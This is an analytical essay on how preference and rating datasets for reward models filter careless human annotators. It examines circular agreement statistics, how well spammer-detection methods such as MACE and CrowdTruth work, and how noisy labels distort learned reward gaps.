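Annotators for *XPASS-Vis* spent about 15 hours rating some 650 artworks, fashion photographs and landscape videos, and saw 36 of them twice. The researchers removed anyone whose mode proportion or average difference between repeated ratings was more than 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average in any of the three categories. They also removed anyone who gave more than 20 per cent of their responses in a category in under 10 seconds for a picture or 30 seconds for a video.

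That gives each person six chances to exceed the first kind of cut-off. If the values follow a bell curve and the six results are independent, about 4 per cent of careful people will exceed at least one cut-off. The rule might therefore have removed about five of the 145 people even if nobody had been careless.

Written reasons were central to the quality checks for Community Alignment, the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Annotators started with ten training tasks, and 9.4 per cent of all training tasks were attention tests. In one test, the user asked for an essay for a school science project, and only one of the four responses was an essay. The others were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. The researchers removed anyone who failed two or more tests. But only about one in ten tasks was a test, so many annotators can't have had two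 tests to fail unless each turn of a conversation counted separately.

During the main phase, annotators had to explain 28 per cent of their choices. Reviewers audited a sample of these explanations, and the researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones, copied text or seemed to be using AI. Auditing explanations can expose people whose clicks look normal. But annotators in France, Italy, Brazil and India had to write their explanations in English, so a poor explanation might reflect weak English. The researchers don't mention checking whether annotators always gave the same answer or favoured one position on the screen.

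### Why the shares removed can't be compared

The researchers removed 58 per cent of the try-on annotations and 11 per cent of the XPASS-Vis annotators, so these figures can't be directly compared as measures of carelessness. In PhyGround the shares of annotations and annotators removed were similar, but they can be very different if a few careless people do much of the annotation.

The type of cut-off matters even more. A fixed limit, such as 80 per cent identical answers, can remove any share of the annotators, including all of them. A limit of 2.5 standard deviations above the average can't. Whatever the data look like, the share of a group that lies more than k standard deviations above its average is at most:

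1 / (1 + k²)

If a cutoff is set 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, at most 13.8 per cent of annotators can fall beyond it on one side. XPASS-Vis used this kind of cutoff for mode proportion and for differences between repeated ratings. Each cutoff could therefore have removed at most 20 of the 145 annotators in any one category, even if half of them had given constant answers.

Researchers also choose cut-offs for reasons unrelated to carelessness. XPASS-Vis set its limit on fast responses at 20 per cent because annotators above it would have had too few usable ratings left to train and test a model of their taste. Its annotators earned standard wages and mostly came from the researchers' own institution, while the try-on study used an anonymous crowd.

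Some projects screen annotators before collecting ratings, so an audit of the finished dataset would miss the people who failed, whether they were guessing or careful. For HPDv3, the dataset of image comparisons described in *HPSv3* (2025), annotators had to match the expected answer on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Someone who guesses has a 0.6 per cent chance of passing. The expected answers came from 20 professional artists, who reached a "convergence rate" of 80 per cent. If that means a typical artist agreed with the group on 80 per cent of pairs, the artist would fail the test about 37 per cent of the time.

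### When filtering guarantees agreement

After removing annotators, the try-on study also filtered questionnaires. It calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that works with any number of people, for each questionnaire and discarded those with an alpha of 0.4 or lower. This left 431,800 annotations. Average agreement rose from 0.286 before filtering to 0.550 afterwards, which the paper presents as evidence of better annotation.

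Much of that rise was guaranteed. The researchers discarded every questionnaire with an alpha of 0.4 or below, so the average of the rest had to be above 0.4, whether or not people answered carefully. The earlier rule against disagreeing with the majority also raises agreement automatically. Only the dummy tasks and the limit on identical answers select people on other grounds, and the paper doesn't report agreement after those two steps alone. The paper also states that 94.5 per cent of the retained questionnaires have an alpha above 0.4. Under the discard rule this should be 100 per cent, so perhaps 94.5 per cent is the share of questionnaires that passed.

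Alpha can also be low if all 50 pictures look about equally natural. Even careful people then have few real differences to agree on, and small variations in their judgement keep alpha low.

A fairer test would be to select annotators using half of the tasks and measure agreement on the other half, so that agreement wouldn't rise just because the same answers were used to select annotators and to measure their agreement.

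XPASS-Vis removed nobody for disagreeing with others, so its figure for agreement between people wasn't inflated by such removals. Agreement was low, at 0.19 to 0.24, as you would expect from a dataset about personal taste. The correlation between a person's first and second ratings of the same item was much higher, at 0.57 to 0.59, but this result is partly circular because the researchers had already removed the people whose repeated ratings differed most.

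### Agreement in NVIDIA's reward-model data

The same circularity affects data made for training reward models. NVIDIA publishes a series of such datasets called HelpSteer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked three to five people to compare each pair of responses. The options ran from −3 (the first response much better) to 3 (the second much better), with no 0 for a tie.

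For each pair, the researchers kept the three answers closest to one another. They dropped the 10 per cent of pairs in which even those three were more than two points apart. For training, they also left out pairs whose rounded average was 0, another 22 per cent. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. The last column of the table shows what the same rules would produce if three people picked from the six options at random.

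| Stage | Reported kappa | Kappa for random answers |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.489 | 0 |
| After removing outliers and widely spread answers | 0.843 | 0.83 |
| After also removing averages of 0 | 0.878 | 0.86 |

Three people can choose from six options in 216 ways. In 60 of these, the answers are no more than two points apart, and in 54 of those 60, all three people prefer the same response. The rules keep only the 60 combinations, so even random answers look like strong agreement after filtering.

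NVIDIA's annotators clearly weren't answering at random. Their kappa was 0.489 before any filtering, and only 10 per cent of pairs failed the limit on spread, whereas 72 per cent would have failed with three random answers. (Pairs with four or five answers pass more easily, because the researchers can pick the closest three.) Those two figures are good evidence about the annotators, but the final kappa of 0.878 is almost worthless for judging them. Wang and colleagues published the starting figure, which makes this comparison possible. They may be right that disputed pairs are bad for training, but that is separate from whether the annotators were reliable.

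In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied similar filtering rules to a larger dataset with more than 6,400 annotators and reported a kappa of 0.890. They attributed this agreement partly to strict recruitment and the removal of "under-performing annotators". Since random answers can score above 0.8 after such filtering, the figure provides little support for that explanation.

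*Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers text, images, video and other media, discarded 15 per cent of its samples because annotators couldn't agree on the better output. It reports an alpha of 0.701 but doesn't make clear whether that includes the discarded samples. *HPSv3* had 9 to 19 people judge each pair of images and used a pair for training only if its confidence level was above 95 per cent. If confidence means the share who chose the same image, the rule required unanimity, since 18 out of 19 is only 94.7 per cent.

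### Signs of answering habits in comparison data

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6 per cent of the time and the first won 36.5 per cent. With about 9,100 pairs, the side test gives a z of roughly 5.5, far more than chance would produce if the order had been random. Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger models may have appeared second more often, or that people may favour the response they read last. When people rated each response separately, the second scored higher in 39.3 per cent of pairs and the first in 33.9 per cent. Either uneven placement of the models or a tendency to rate the second response more kindly would explain both results. A few annotators who always chose the second response would also add to the difference, but only results for individual annotators could reveal them.

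HelpSteer3-Preference reports an average preference of −0.003 and interprets this as a sign of low position bias. But the choices of annotators who always pick the first response and those who always pick the second would cancel out in the average, so a value near zero doesn't rule out position bias in individual annotators.

The HelpSteer3 team also found that groups of annotators used the scale differently. Most ratings were near −2 or 2 on general, science and programming questions, where the contractor Scale AI managed the annotators. Most were near 0 on multilingual questions, where a company called Translated managed them. The team suggests that Scale AI may train people to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier because they came from an older collection called ShareGPT, and so produced smaller differences between the responses.

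Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, but their answers clustered near 0. The programming prompts also came from ShareGPT, but their answers were mostly near −2 or 2. Whatever the cause, an auditor who compared individuals across the two contractors could mistake a difference between projects for a difference between people.

MultiPref would be a good dataset for a more thorough audit. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses it to train reward models, 227 people judged 10,461 pairs, and each pair was judged by two crowd workers and two people with a graduate degree in the subject. Each person gave about 184 judgements on average, and roughly a quarter of the judgements are ties. An annotator with that many judgements who chose one side more than about 63 per cent of the time, excluding ties, would have a z above 3, provided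 that the sides were random and the data identify who gave each judgement.

Dropping disputed pairs from MultiPref would remove much of the data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in about 39 per cent of pairs, even after setting aside those with only ties or slight preferences.

### What researchers and companies publish

Outsiders know far less than this about the annotators of most datasets. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025, using the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details. In a test on 72 tasks, the model matched the final human verdicts about as well as individual people matched one another.

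| Detail | Share of tasks for which papers reported it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Published guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Papers reported who the annotators were more often than how the researchers prepared them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers that mentioned annotation in the title or abstract, so the share of papers reporting these details may be lower across the whole field. They also stress that researchers may have taken a step without reporting it.

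Papers in which people judged the outputs of AI models left out details of recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often than papers in which people created a new dataset, although the main claims of model evaluation papers often depend on those judgements. A checklist that major conferences introduced in 2022 had no clear effect on reporting, which had been improving before then and improved more slowly afterwards.

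Large companies vary in what they disclose. Meta's researchers describe the attention tests, pass marks and hourly pay for Community Alignment, but give the number of people removed only as "350+", with no breakdown by reason. NVIDIA publishes its annotation guidelines and the countries its annotators live in, but for HelpSteer3-Preference it doesn't explain how it or its contractors identified under-performing annotators, or say how many they removed.

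Contractors often check the data before the developer sees them, which makes it harder to trace how much was rejected. For the original *HelpSteer* dataset (2023), Scale AI had at least two people review each annotation, and NVIDIA then ran its own checks. The paper reports that 37,120 samples remained, but not how many either company had rejected.

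## Are flagged annotators careless, or do they disagree?

PhyGround's filter removed 107 of 459 annotators, but nobody knows how many of the 107 were careless. To check how often a filter is right, researchers need a dataset that still contains the bad annotators and an independent judgement of who they are. Fleisig and colleagues found two such datasets and tested three common filters on them.

### Filters tested on known spammers

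| | DICES-350 | Mechanical Turk survey |
|---|---|---|
| What people answered | How safe 350 conversations with AI systems were | 16 questions about their own experience of crowd work |
| Options | 3 | 7 |
| Annotators | 123 | 207 |
| Known spammers | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |

Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators in three ways: by MACE's estimate of how often each made a real attempt, by CrowdTruth's weighted agreement score, and by average kappa with everyone else. For each ranking, they removed the lowest-scoring annotator, then the lowest two, and so on. They also removed annotators at random.

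Accuracy here is the share of annotators whom a filter classed correctly as spammers or as genuine. Removing nobody is 85 per cent accurate on DICES-350, because 104 of the 123 annotators were genuine, and 81 per cent accurate on the survey. Since removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing a genuine annotator subtracts one, a filter beats removing nobody only if most of the people it removes are spammers.

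On DICES-350, MACE and kappa met that standard when they removed fewer than 10 per cent of annotators, and they did best at 2 to 4 per cent. CrowdTruth soon fell below it as it removed more annotators. On the survey, no method did better than keeping everyone, so at every cut-off at least half of the people removed were genuine.

Even the best cut-off leaves most spammers in place, because it removes only 4% of the 123 annotators, or about five people, and DICES-350 had 19 spammers. This accuracy measure counts keeping a spammer and removing a good annotator as equally bad, so a developer more concerned about spam might choose to remove more people.

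Filtering also changed the average labels. For each item, Fleisig and colleagues compared the average answer of the remaining people with that of all the genuine annotators. On the survey, the two averages stayed close until a filter had removed about 5 per cent of people, then moved apart. On DICES-350, the gap grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other methods. All three filters also tended to reduce the variation in answers to each item, CrowdTruth most of all, while random removal did not. This would happen if the filters were removing genuine annotators with unusual opinions.

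### Fixed and random spammers

Most of the known spammers had scores similar to those of genuine annotators and spread their answers about as evenly. Those who stood out, most visibly on DICES-350, had very low entropy, meaning they gave the same few answers most of the time.

Fleisig and colleagues simulated two kinds of spammer to find out how much this matters. Random spammers picked answers at random, and fixed spammers always gave the most common answer in the dataset. The table shows which filters worked better than keeping every annotator.

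| Simulated spammers | DICES-350 | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Random | MACE, CrowdTruth and kappa | MACE, CrowdTruth and kappa |
| Fixed | MACE only, with perfect accuracy | None |

Agreement is a poor way to find fixed spammers when opinions differ. Suppose that, for every conversation, 60 per cent of careful annotators answer "safe", 20 per cent "unsure" and 20 per cent "unsafe" because their views differ. A fixed spammer who always answers "safe" matches a randomly chosen careful annotator 60 per cent of the time. Two careful annotators match only 44 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²), and someone who clicks at random matches a careful annotator 33 per cent of the time. A filter that removes the people with the lowest agreement will therefore remove the random clickers first, then the careful annotators, and the fixed spammer last.

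This explains why CrowdTruth fails, but not why kappa does. An annotator who always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0 with anyone whose answers vary, so they should rank near the bottom. One possible cause is that kappa is undefined for two fixed spammers who both always answer "safe". Their observed and expected agreement are both 1, so the formula gives 0/0, and the ranking depends on how the software handles undefined values.

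MACE accounts for spammers who always give the same answer, but it failed on the survey because one answer was the most common for most of the questions. MACE treated that answer as correct each time, so these spammers appeared to make no mistakes, while genuine workers whose opinions differed looked less competent.

On DICES-350, kappa detected real spammers about as well as MACE did, even though it missed the simulated fixed ones. So the real spammers can't all have behaved like the simulated ones. Perhaps some repeated a less common answer, which would have lowered their agreement with everyone else.

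Two datasets are not much evidence, and neither consists of people comparing or scoring chatbot replies for a reward model. The 22 datasets that Fleisig and colleagues considered included two of that kind, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, but these don't identify the spammers. The survey also has only 16 answers per person, too few to measure anyone's entropy precisely.

The labels for the "known" spammers are a bigger problem. Earlier researchers assigned them using attention checks, data such as timing, and the answers themselves, and Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that some may be wrong. If some of the people labelled as spammers were careful annotators who missed an attention check, that would explain why their answers looked careful. And if the earlier researchers looked for repetitive answers, they were more likely to label people with low entropy as spammers. Both of the main findings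 about spammers could therefore partly reflect how those researchers chose them. The Phrase Detectives dataset would have avoided this problem because its spammers had identified themselves, but its creators no longer have those data.

### Can uniform answers reveal carelessness?

Survey researchers can get around the labelling problem by telling people to answer carelessly. Goldammer, Annen and colleagues (2020) did this in *Careless responding in questionnaire measures* with 359 Swiss conscripts, who answered questions about their platoon leader and their own attitudes to military service. One group answered carefully throughout. The other two answered half of the questions carefully. For the rest, one group had to choose any option "no matter whether it applies to you or not", and the other had to give the opposite of their true answer, so that a 5 became a 1.

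Goldammer and colleagues used the same scoring as in their 2024 experiments, in which guessing gives 0.5. The longest run scored 0.44 and low variability scored 0.35, so careful people tended to look more suspicious than careless ones on both measures. The researchers concluded that both were ineffective. A measure of whether each person gave similar answers to related questions scored 0.94.

Denison and Wiernik (2022), in *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous*, replied that the experiment had not produced the behaviour these two measures are meant to find. Participants told to give the opposite of their true answer have to read the question and form an opinion, which is not careless. The other instruction encourages people to spread their answers across the options. People who are actually careless do sometimes repeat one answer, and Denison and Wiernik cite a study by Johnson in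 which 3.5 per cent of participants did so. They suggested telling people to finish as fast as possible while still appearing careful.

The conscripts in the 2024 experiments got very similar instructions, and both measures were still weak, possibly because the conscripts were also trying to avoid detection. But Goldammer and colleagues also ran two experiments on Prolific in which they told people to act uninterested and promised no penalty. Among people who were careless throughout, the longest run scored 0.70 and 0.69 in the two experiments, and low variability scored 0.60 and 0.66. The best measures scored above 0.9. Goldammer and colleagues still recommend against using either the longest run or low variability.

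Denison and Wiernik were right about the 2020 experiment, but the later ones support a narrower conclusion, that most careless people don't give uniform answers. A check for uniform answers can still add something to an auditor's other checks, provided that few careful people give such answers. Suppose one careless person in ten gives uniform answers, and the check finds all of them but ranks everyone else at random. Its score would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from random ranking, even though the check found everyone it was designed to find.

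### Careful people who always give the same answer

In *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, Reuning and Plutzer (2020) call identical answers valid if the person was motivated to read the questions carefully and answer truthfully. For example, a teenager who has never been bullied should answer "never" to every question about bullying. To estimate how often careful people give identical answers, they simulated groups of 1,000 such people answering five questions about life satisfaction, each with six options.

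In the simulation, a person's private answer to each question is:

private answer = λ × true satisfaction + random error

The number λ measures how closely the question reflects true satisfaction. Each simulated person picks the option nearest to their private answer. They are all careful, so all of the identical answers are valid.

| Questions | Share giving the same answer to all five |
|---|---|
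| Similar to the real survey | 7.3% |
| With less random error | 11.4% |
| Reflecting satisfaction more closely | 11.0% |
| With both improvements | 16.3% |

Better questions therefore produce more uniform answers. In the real survey of older Americans on which the simulation was based, 16.4 per cent gave the same answer to all five questions. Reuning and Plutzer point out that this is close to the rate in the last row, and warn that removing these people might remove mainly careful ones. However, the first row, which they designed to resemble the real survey, produced only 7.3 per cent. Unless the real questions were better than the simulated ones in that row, more than half of the uniform answers need another explanation, and carelessness is an obvious candidate.

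Removing careful people also distorted the results. In the simulated data, people who had experienced more discrimination were less satisfied with their lives. When Reuning and Plutzer removed everyone who gave the same answer to every question, that effect shrank by 13 per cent with the first set of questions and by 24 per cent with the last. Most of the people removed had chosen one of the two end options, so the filter removed the most and least satisfied people.

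Wording one of the five questions in the opposite direction reduced valid identical answers from 7.3 per cent to 0.14 per cent. Reversing a question helps less on a scale with a neutral middle option, because someone who is neutral about everything can still choose the middle option for every question.

Annotators who score a reply on several criteria are in a similar position to the people in the simulation if every criterion mostly reflects overall quality. *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use*, a study of survey answers, also notes that people can validly give similar answers to questions about the same thing.

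Denison and Wiernik suggest asking which patterns a careful person could not produce. A careful person could give the same answer to every question about good moods, though that is unlikely. Identical answers to a short personality test make no sense, because some of its questions are opposites. By that standard, choosing the left reply in all 100 comparisons with randomised sides is strong evidence that the annotator wasn't choosing on quality. Giving 100 replies a rating of 5 is much weaker evidence if most of them were good.

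### Effort, bias and reliability

A flag can point to too little effort, to a bias, or to low reliability, and auditors need different evidence for each.

| Property | What the auditor wants to know | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Did the annotator read the outputs? | Time per item, records of what happened on the page |
| Bias | Do their judgements consistently lean one way? | Repeated items together with other people's ratings |
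| Reliability | Do their answers carry usable information? | Repeated items, known-answer questions |

An annotator's effort, reliability and bias can vary separately. Someone may work hard but be unreliable because they misunderstood the scale, or be biased but perfectly consistent. These properties also don't divide annotators neatly into good and bad. In PluriHarms, for example, inconsistency depended much more on the theme of the requests than on the person.

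Timing can justify reading a flag as low effort. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated how harmful AI-generated images were. Software flagged raters whose behaviour crossed a threshold on any of five patterns, and the researchers reviewed each flagged rater by hand before deciding. When a rater's total time was low, the researchers checked the time spent on each item. They took less than 10 to 15 seconds on most items, with an occasional long pause, as a sign of poor work. A low total alone could have come from a few skipped items.

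In one case simulated in *NUTMEG* (2025), bias, meaning a consistent difference from the majority, is the right explanation. The paper presents a statistical model that tries to separate spam from disagreement between groups of annotators. Its simulations had a majority and a minority who judged some items differently, and everyone in both groups sometimes gave spam answers. Because the answers were simulated, the sincere ones were known. Standard models that expect one right answer per item could make good annotators look poor when they disagreed systematically.

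NUTMEG's estimates of real disagreement were mostly accurate, but they were too high when there was very little and too low when there was a great deal. The method also needs enough minority annotators on each item, because the shared opinion of only one or two is hard to distinguish from accidental clicks. No statistical test can decide whether the minority's lean is a bias or a legitimate view, because that depends on whose preferences the reward model should represent.

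Ethayarajh and Jurafsky removed people from their DALL-E experiment for giving two probabilities that added up to far more than 100 per cent. Low reliability is probably the best explanation for many of these cases. All 60 workers had an approval rate above 98 per cent, had completed at least 100 earlier tasks, and were paid about $18 an hour. Even those who didn't understand probability may have looked carefully at every picture and known which one they preferred. Their percentages were unusable as probabilities, but the same people might have given good data if they had simply been asked which picture was better.

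### How often a flag is right

Even when a check looks only for low effort, the chance that a flag is correct depends on how many annotators are careless. Suppose 150 of 1,000 annotators are careless, and a check catches half of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 75 careless annotators and about 43 others, so about 64 per cent of its flags are correct. The table shows how the same check performs with other shares of careless annotators.

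| Careless annotators per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 48 | 34% |
| 150 | 75 | 43 | 64% |
| 330 | 165 | 34 | 83% |

These shares are realistic for surveys. Goldammer and colleagues suggested in 2020 that researchers should expect at least 10 to 15 per cent of people to be careless, and they classed 33 per cent of people in a second study as careless. A well-run annotation project with vetted experts may have far fewer careless annotators, in which case most flags could be wrong.

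The check in the example is realistic too. In their 2024 experiments with conscripts, Goldammer and colleagues mixed in three absurd statements, such as "I have never used a computer". At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of careful people, these statements caught 47 per cent of people who were careless throughout, but only 35 per cent of those who were careless in the last third of one questionnaire and 12 per cent in another. If 15 per cent of people were careless and the check caught only 12 per cent of them, just three flags in ten would be right.

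Removing everyone the example check flags also leaves 75 careless annotators among the remaining 882. It lowers the share of careless annotators from 15 to 8.5 per cent but removes 43 careful ones.

Removing anyone who fails at least one of several checks catches more careless people, but each removal is less likely to be correct. The 2020 experiment used five checks, each of which wrongly flagged 5 per cent of careful people. Together, the checks caught 96 per cent of careless people but also flagged 21 per cent of careful ones. If 15 per cent of people were careless, only 45 per cent of those flagged would be. When the researchers tightened each check so that it wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of careful people, the five together caught 75 per cent of the careless and flagged 4 per cent of the careful. If 15 per cent of people were again careless, 77 per cent of flags would be correct.

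### Who loses most from filtering

A check with an average false-alarm rate of 5 per cent can still wrongly flag some groups of careful annotators much more often than others. Suppose it wrongly flags one group, a tenth of careful annotators, 23 per cent of the time and everyone else 3 per cent of the time. The overall rate is still 5 per cent, but the small group receives nearly half of the wrong flags.

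Several surveys have compared the people who fail attention checks with the people who pass:

- **Country.** *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* used two attention checks. Of the people who reached each one, 4 per cent failed the first and 24 per cent failed the second. People in Brazil, India and Türkiye failed often, while people in Romania, Uruguay and the United Kingdom seldom did.
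- **Age and income.** For *Understanding, Trusting, and Applying Scientific Insights to Improve Your Health*, researchers excluded 218 of 923 Americans who had finished a survey, because they failed at least two of three checks. Those who remained were considerably older and had slightly higher incomes. Gender and education made no significant difference.
- **Race.** In *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources*, students who identified as Black or African American were more likely to fail at least one check. The researchers found no significant link with gender, age or year of study.

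None of these surveys establishes who was actually careless, so none shows that the checks were unfair. If younger people do pay less attention, an accurate check will remove more of them. But a clumsy translation or an unfamiliar interface could make careful people in some countries fail more often.

The student study suggests that excluding people who fail checks can achieve very little. It measured how consistently students answered related questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Dropping the 55 students who failed any check raised consistency from 0.931 to 0.935 for questions about worry, but lowered it from 0.872 to 0.865 for questions about stress. Excluding them would also have made the sample less representative.

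Filters based on agreement can also affect political groups unequally. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, applied the same CrowdTruth cut-off to two datasets of offensive online comments. It removed 9 Republicans, 8 Democrats and 8 Independents from one dataset, but 12 Republicans, 3 Democrats and 2 Independents from the other.

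These counts are small, and they are not rates because they don't account for how many people were in each group. In the second dataset, each person rated 20 comments that only four others had rated, so a few unusual raters could have pushed someone else below the cut-off.

Filtering still had a noticeable effect on that dataset. Before it, Republicans agreed with one another less than Democrats did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19 against 0.28. Afterwards the figures were 0.31 and 0.29, so anyone who saw only the filtered data would conclude that Republicans were as united as Democrats about which comments were toxic. Pandita and colleagues don't know whether the 12 people were careless or disagreed with the others, and they warn that CrowdTruth tends to remove disagreement.

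There is little published evidence about individual annotators whom a company banned by mistake. Memos about Scale AI's work for Google called for removing contributors from whole countries, which must have affected careful people, but the memos don't show how many. Survey research offers indirect evidence. Goldammer and colleagues cite studies in which attention checks wrongly flagged many careful participants. They also cite *I'm paid biweekly, just not by leprechauns*, in which Curran and Hauser asked people to justify "wrong" answers to absurd statements, and many had a reasonable explanation.

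Mistaken removals are also hard to find afterwards. Fleisig and colleagues asked other researchers to share the answers of annotators they had removed, but those answers had often been lost. Without them, nobody can check whether a removed annotator had been careless.

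## What do degenerate annotations do to a reward model, and how can they be handled?

Filters miss many careless annotators, so some of their answers end up in the training data. We can use the Bradley–Terry model to calculate how those answers change the scores a reward model learns.

Suppose a share ρ of the labels in a set of comparisons ignores the replies, and the interface shows each reply on the left half the time. A careless label then favours reply A with probability ½, whether the annotator flips a coin or always clicks left. The share of all labels that favour A is:

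P(A chosen) = (1 − ρ) × σ(Δ) + ρ/2

Δ is the true gap between the two replies' scores. A reward model that exactly fits this share learns the gap that would produce it. The table shows the result when 20 per cent of labels are careless (ρ = 0.2).

| True gap | Careful annotators who pick A | All labels for A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 1.42 |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 2.05 |

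The replies stay in the same order, because A still gets more than half of the labels whenever it is the better reply. The gaps between them shrink, and large gaps shrink proportionally more. The gap of 0.5 loses about a fifth of its size, and the gap of 4 loses about half. No learned gap can exceed 2.20, because A never gets more than 90 per cent of the labels.

The shrunken gaps are also inconsistent with each other. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, the model should learn a gap of 1.42 for each of those pairs, which sum to 2.84, but a gap of only 2.05 for A against C. No three scores fit all three gaps, so the model can only approximate them.

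Careless labels also increase the amount of data needed. For close pairs, they shrink the better reply's lead by a factor of 1 − ρ, so identifying the better reply takes 1/(1 − ρ)² times as many labels. At ρ = 0.2, 1,000 labels provide about as much information as 640 careful ones. Collecting more labels makes the order of the replies clearer but doesn't restore the distances between their rewards.

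Annotation problems may not be visible from the comparisons alone. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) use the same formula to describe how chatbot users choose between two replies. They point out that if fully attentive users prefer one model 60 per cent of the time, the votes look the same as if everyone preferred that model but paid attention to only a fifth of the replies. Distinguishing these cases requires outside information, such as a set of comparisons judged by experts.

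### When careless answers favour one system

Random display order keeps careless labels from favouring either reply. If one system's replies always appear on the left, and careless annotators always click left, all of their labels go to that system:

P(left system chosen) = (1 − ρ) × σ(Δ) + ρ

With ρ = 0.2, two equally good systems split the labels 60 to 40 in favour of the one on the left, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.41 between them. The left system would appear equal to the other if it were really 0.51 worse. Collecting more labels makes these estimates more precise but does not remove the bias.

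A reward model usually receives the text of a reply but not its position on the screen. It can still learn annotators' bias towards the reply on the left if the system shown there has a recognisable style. It also learns to prefer longer replies when annotators always choose them, since length is easy to learn from text.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect reward models to learn any such shift, because it pushes similar comparisons in the same direction. In their example of strained annotators, an even split became 53 to 47, which corresponds to a learned reward gap of 0.12. The gap is small, but a language model trained to score highly may produce more and more of whatever receives the extra reward.

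More reassuringly, *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, one-sided errors affect training like random ones. An annotator who always prefers GPT-4's replies to GPT-3.5's, for example, makes one-sided errors. The proof uses the fact that swapping the two replies and reversing the label leaves a comparison's meaning unchanged. This works well for a habit tied to position, but it is harder to rely on in the GPT-4 example because GPT-4's style stays in the text after the swap.

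### What constant ratings do

Annotator A, who rates everything 4, does the most damage when A rates only some of the replies. Suppose a poor reply gets two careful ratings of 2 and a 4 from A, averaging 2.67. A slightly better reply gets careful ratings of 2, 3 and 2, averaging 2.33. The worse reply ranks higher because A happened to rate it and not the other.

If A had been one of three people rating every reply, the replies would have stayed in the same order, and the distances between them would have shrunk by a third.

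Subtracting each person's average turns all of A's 4s into 0s. This removes the upward shift, but the 0s contain no information and pull a reply's score towards the middle. If the careful annotators each average 3.3, the first reply now scores −0.87 and the second −0.97, which is still the wrong order. Leaving out A's ratings lowers the first reply to −1.30 and corrects the order. Turning each person's ratings into comparisons has the same effect, because A's ratings produce only ties.

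### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers usually study noise by flipping some of the labels in a comparison dataset at random. Flipping 10 per cent of labels has the same effect as having annotators answer 20 per cent of items by coin toss, since half of the coin tosses match the careful answer. If 50 per cent of the labels are flipped, they contain no information.

In the most detailed of these experiments, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) flipped up to 50 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons between chatbot replies. Wu then trained reward models based on two language models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). The average gap in score between preferred and rejected replies halved when 16 per cent of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 33 per cent for Gemma.

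The formula predicts halving at about 10 per cent for a true gap of 4, 20 per cent for a gap of 2, and at most 25 per cent for very small gaps. DeBERTa's result matches these predictions, but Gemma's is too high. The formula assumes that the model fits the share of labels for each pair exactly, which a model trained on one label per pair may not do.

Accuracy changed much less than the gaps did, as you would expect if the order is preserved. Flipping 10 per cent of labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, a drop few developers would investigate. But it changed the model's preference on 11 per cent of pairs, so most of the changes must have cancelled out in the accuracy figure. As the noise increased, the correlation between reward scores and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped.

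The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Wu flipped the labels on either the 30 per cent of pairs with the largest difference in score or the 30 per cent with the smallest. Flipping the large-difference pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while flipping the close ones nearly destroyed it. Annotators who skim the replies probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so their mistakes may do more harm than the same number of random errors.

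To measure the effect on a chatbot's output, Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and let each reward model choose the best. The reward model trained on the original labels then judged the choices. The one trained with half of its labels flipped did no better than picking at random, although its own scores kept rising as it chose from more replies. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation, but any reward model's top score will rise or stay level as replies are added, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32.

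Two other experiments also found a gradual decline:

- *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2's graded choices and replaced some of them with random ones. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two replies, the model scored 0.804 with 25 per cent random labels, 0.757 with 50 per cent, 0.722 with 75 per cent and 0.532 with all labels random. Guessing would give 0.5.
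- In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), the accuracy of an ordinary reward model trained on the carefully selected Skywork-Reward data fell from 83.85 to 60.60 per cent as the researchers flipped labels.

A dataset with half of its labels replaced still produced a usable reward model, which is encouraging. But as the noise increased, the scores for reasoning questions fell from 0.722 to 0.619 and then rose to 0.724, so chance probably affects the results for individual categories.

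The finished chatbot may perform worse than expected from the reward model's accuracy. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10 per cent increase in flipped labels can reduce an aligned model's win rate by 30 per cent.

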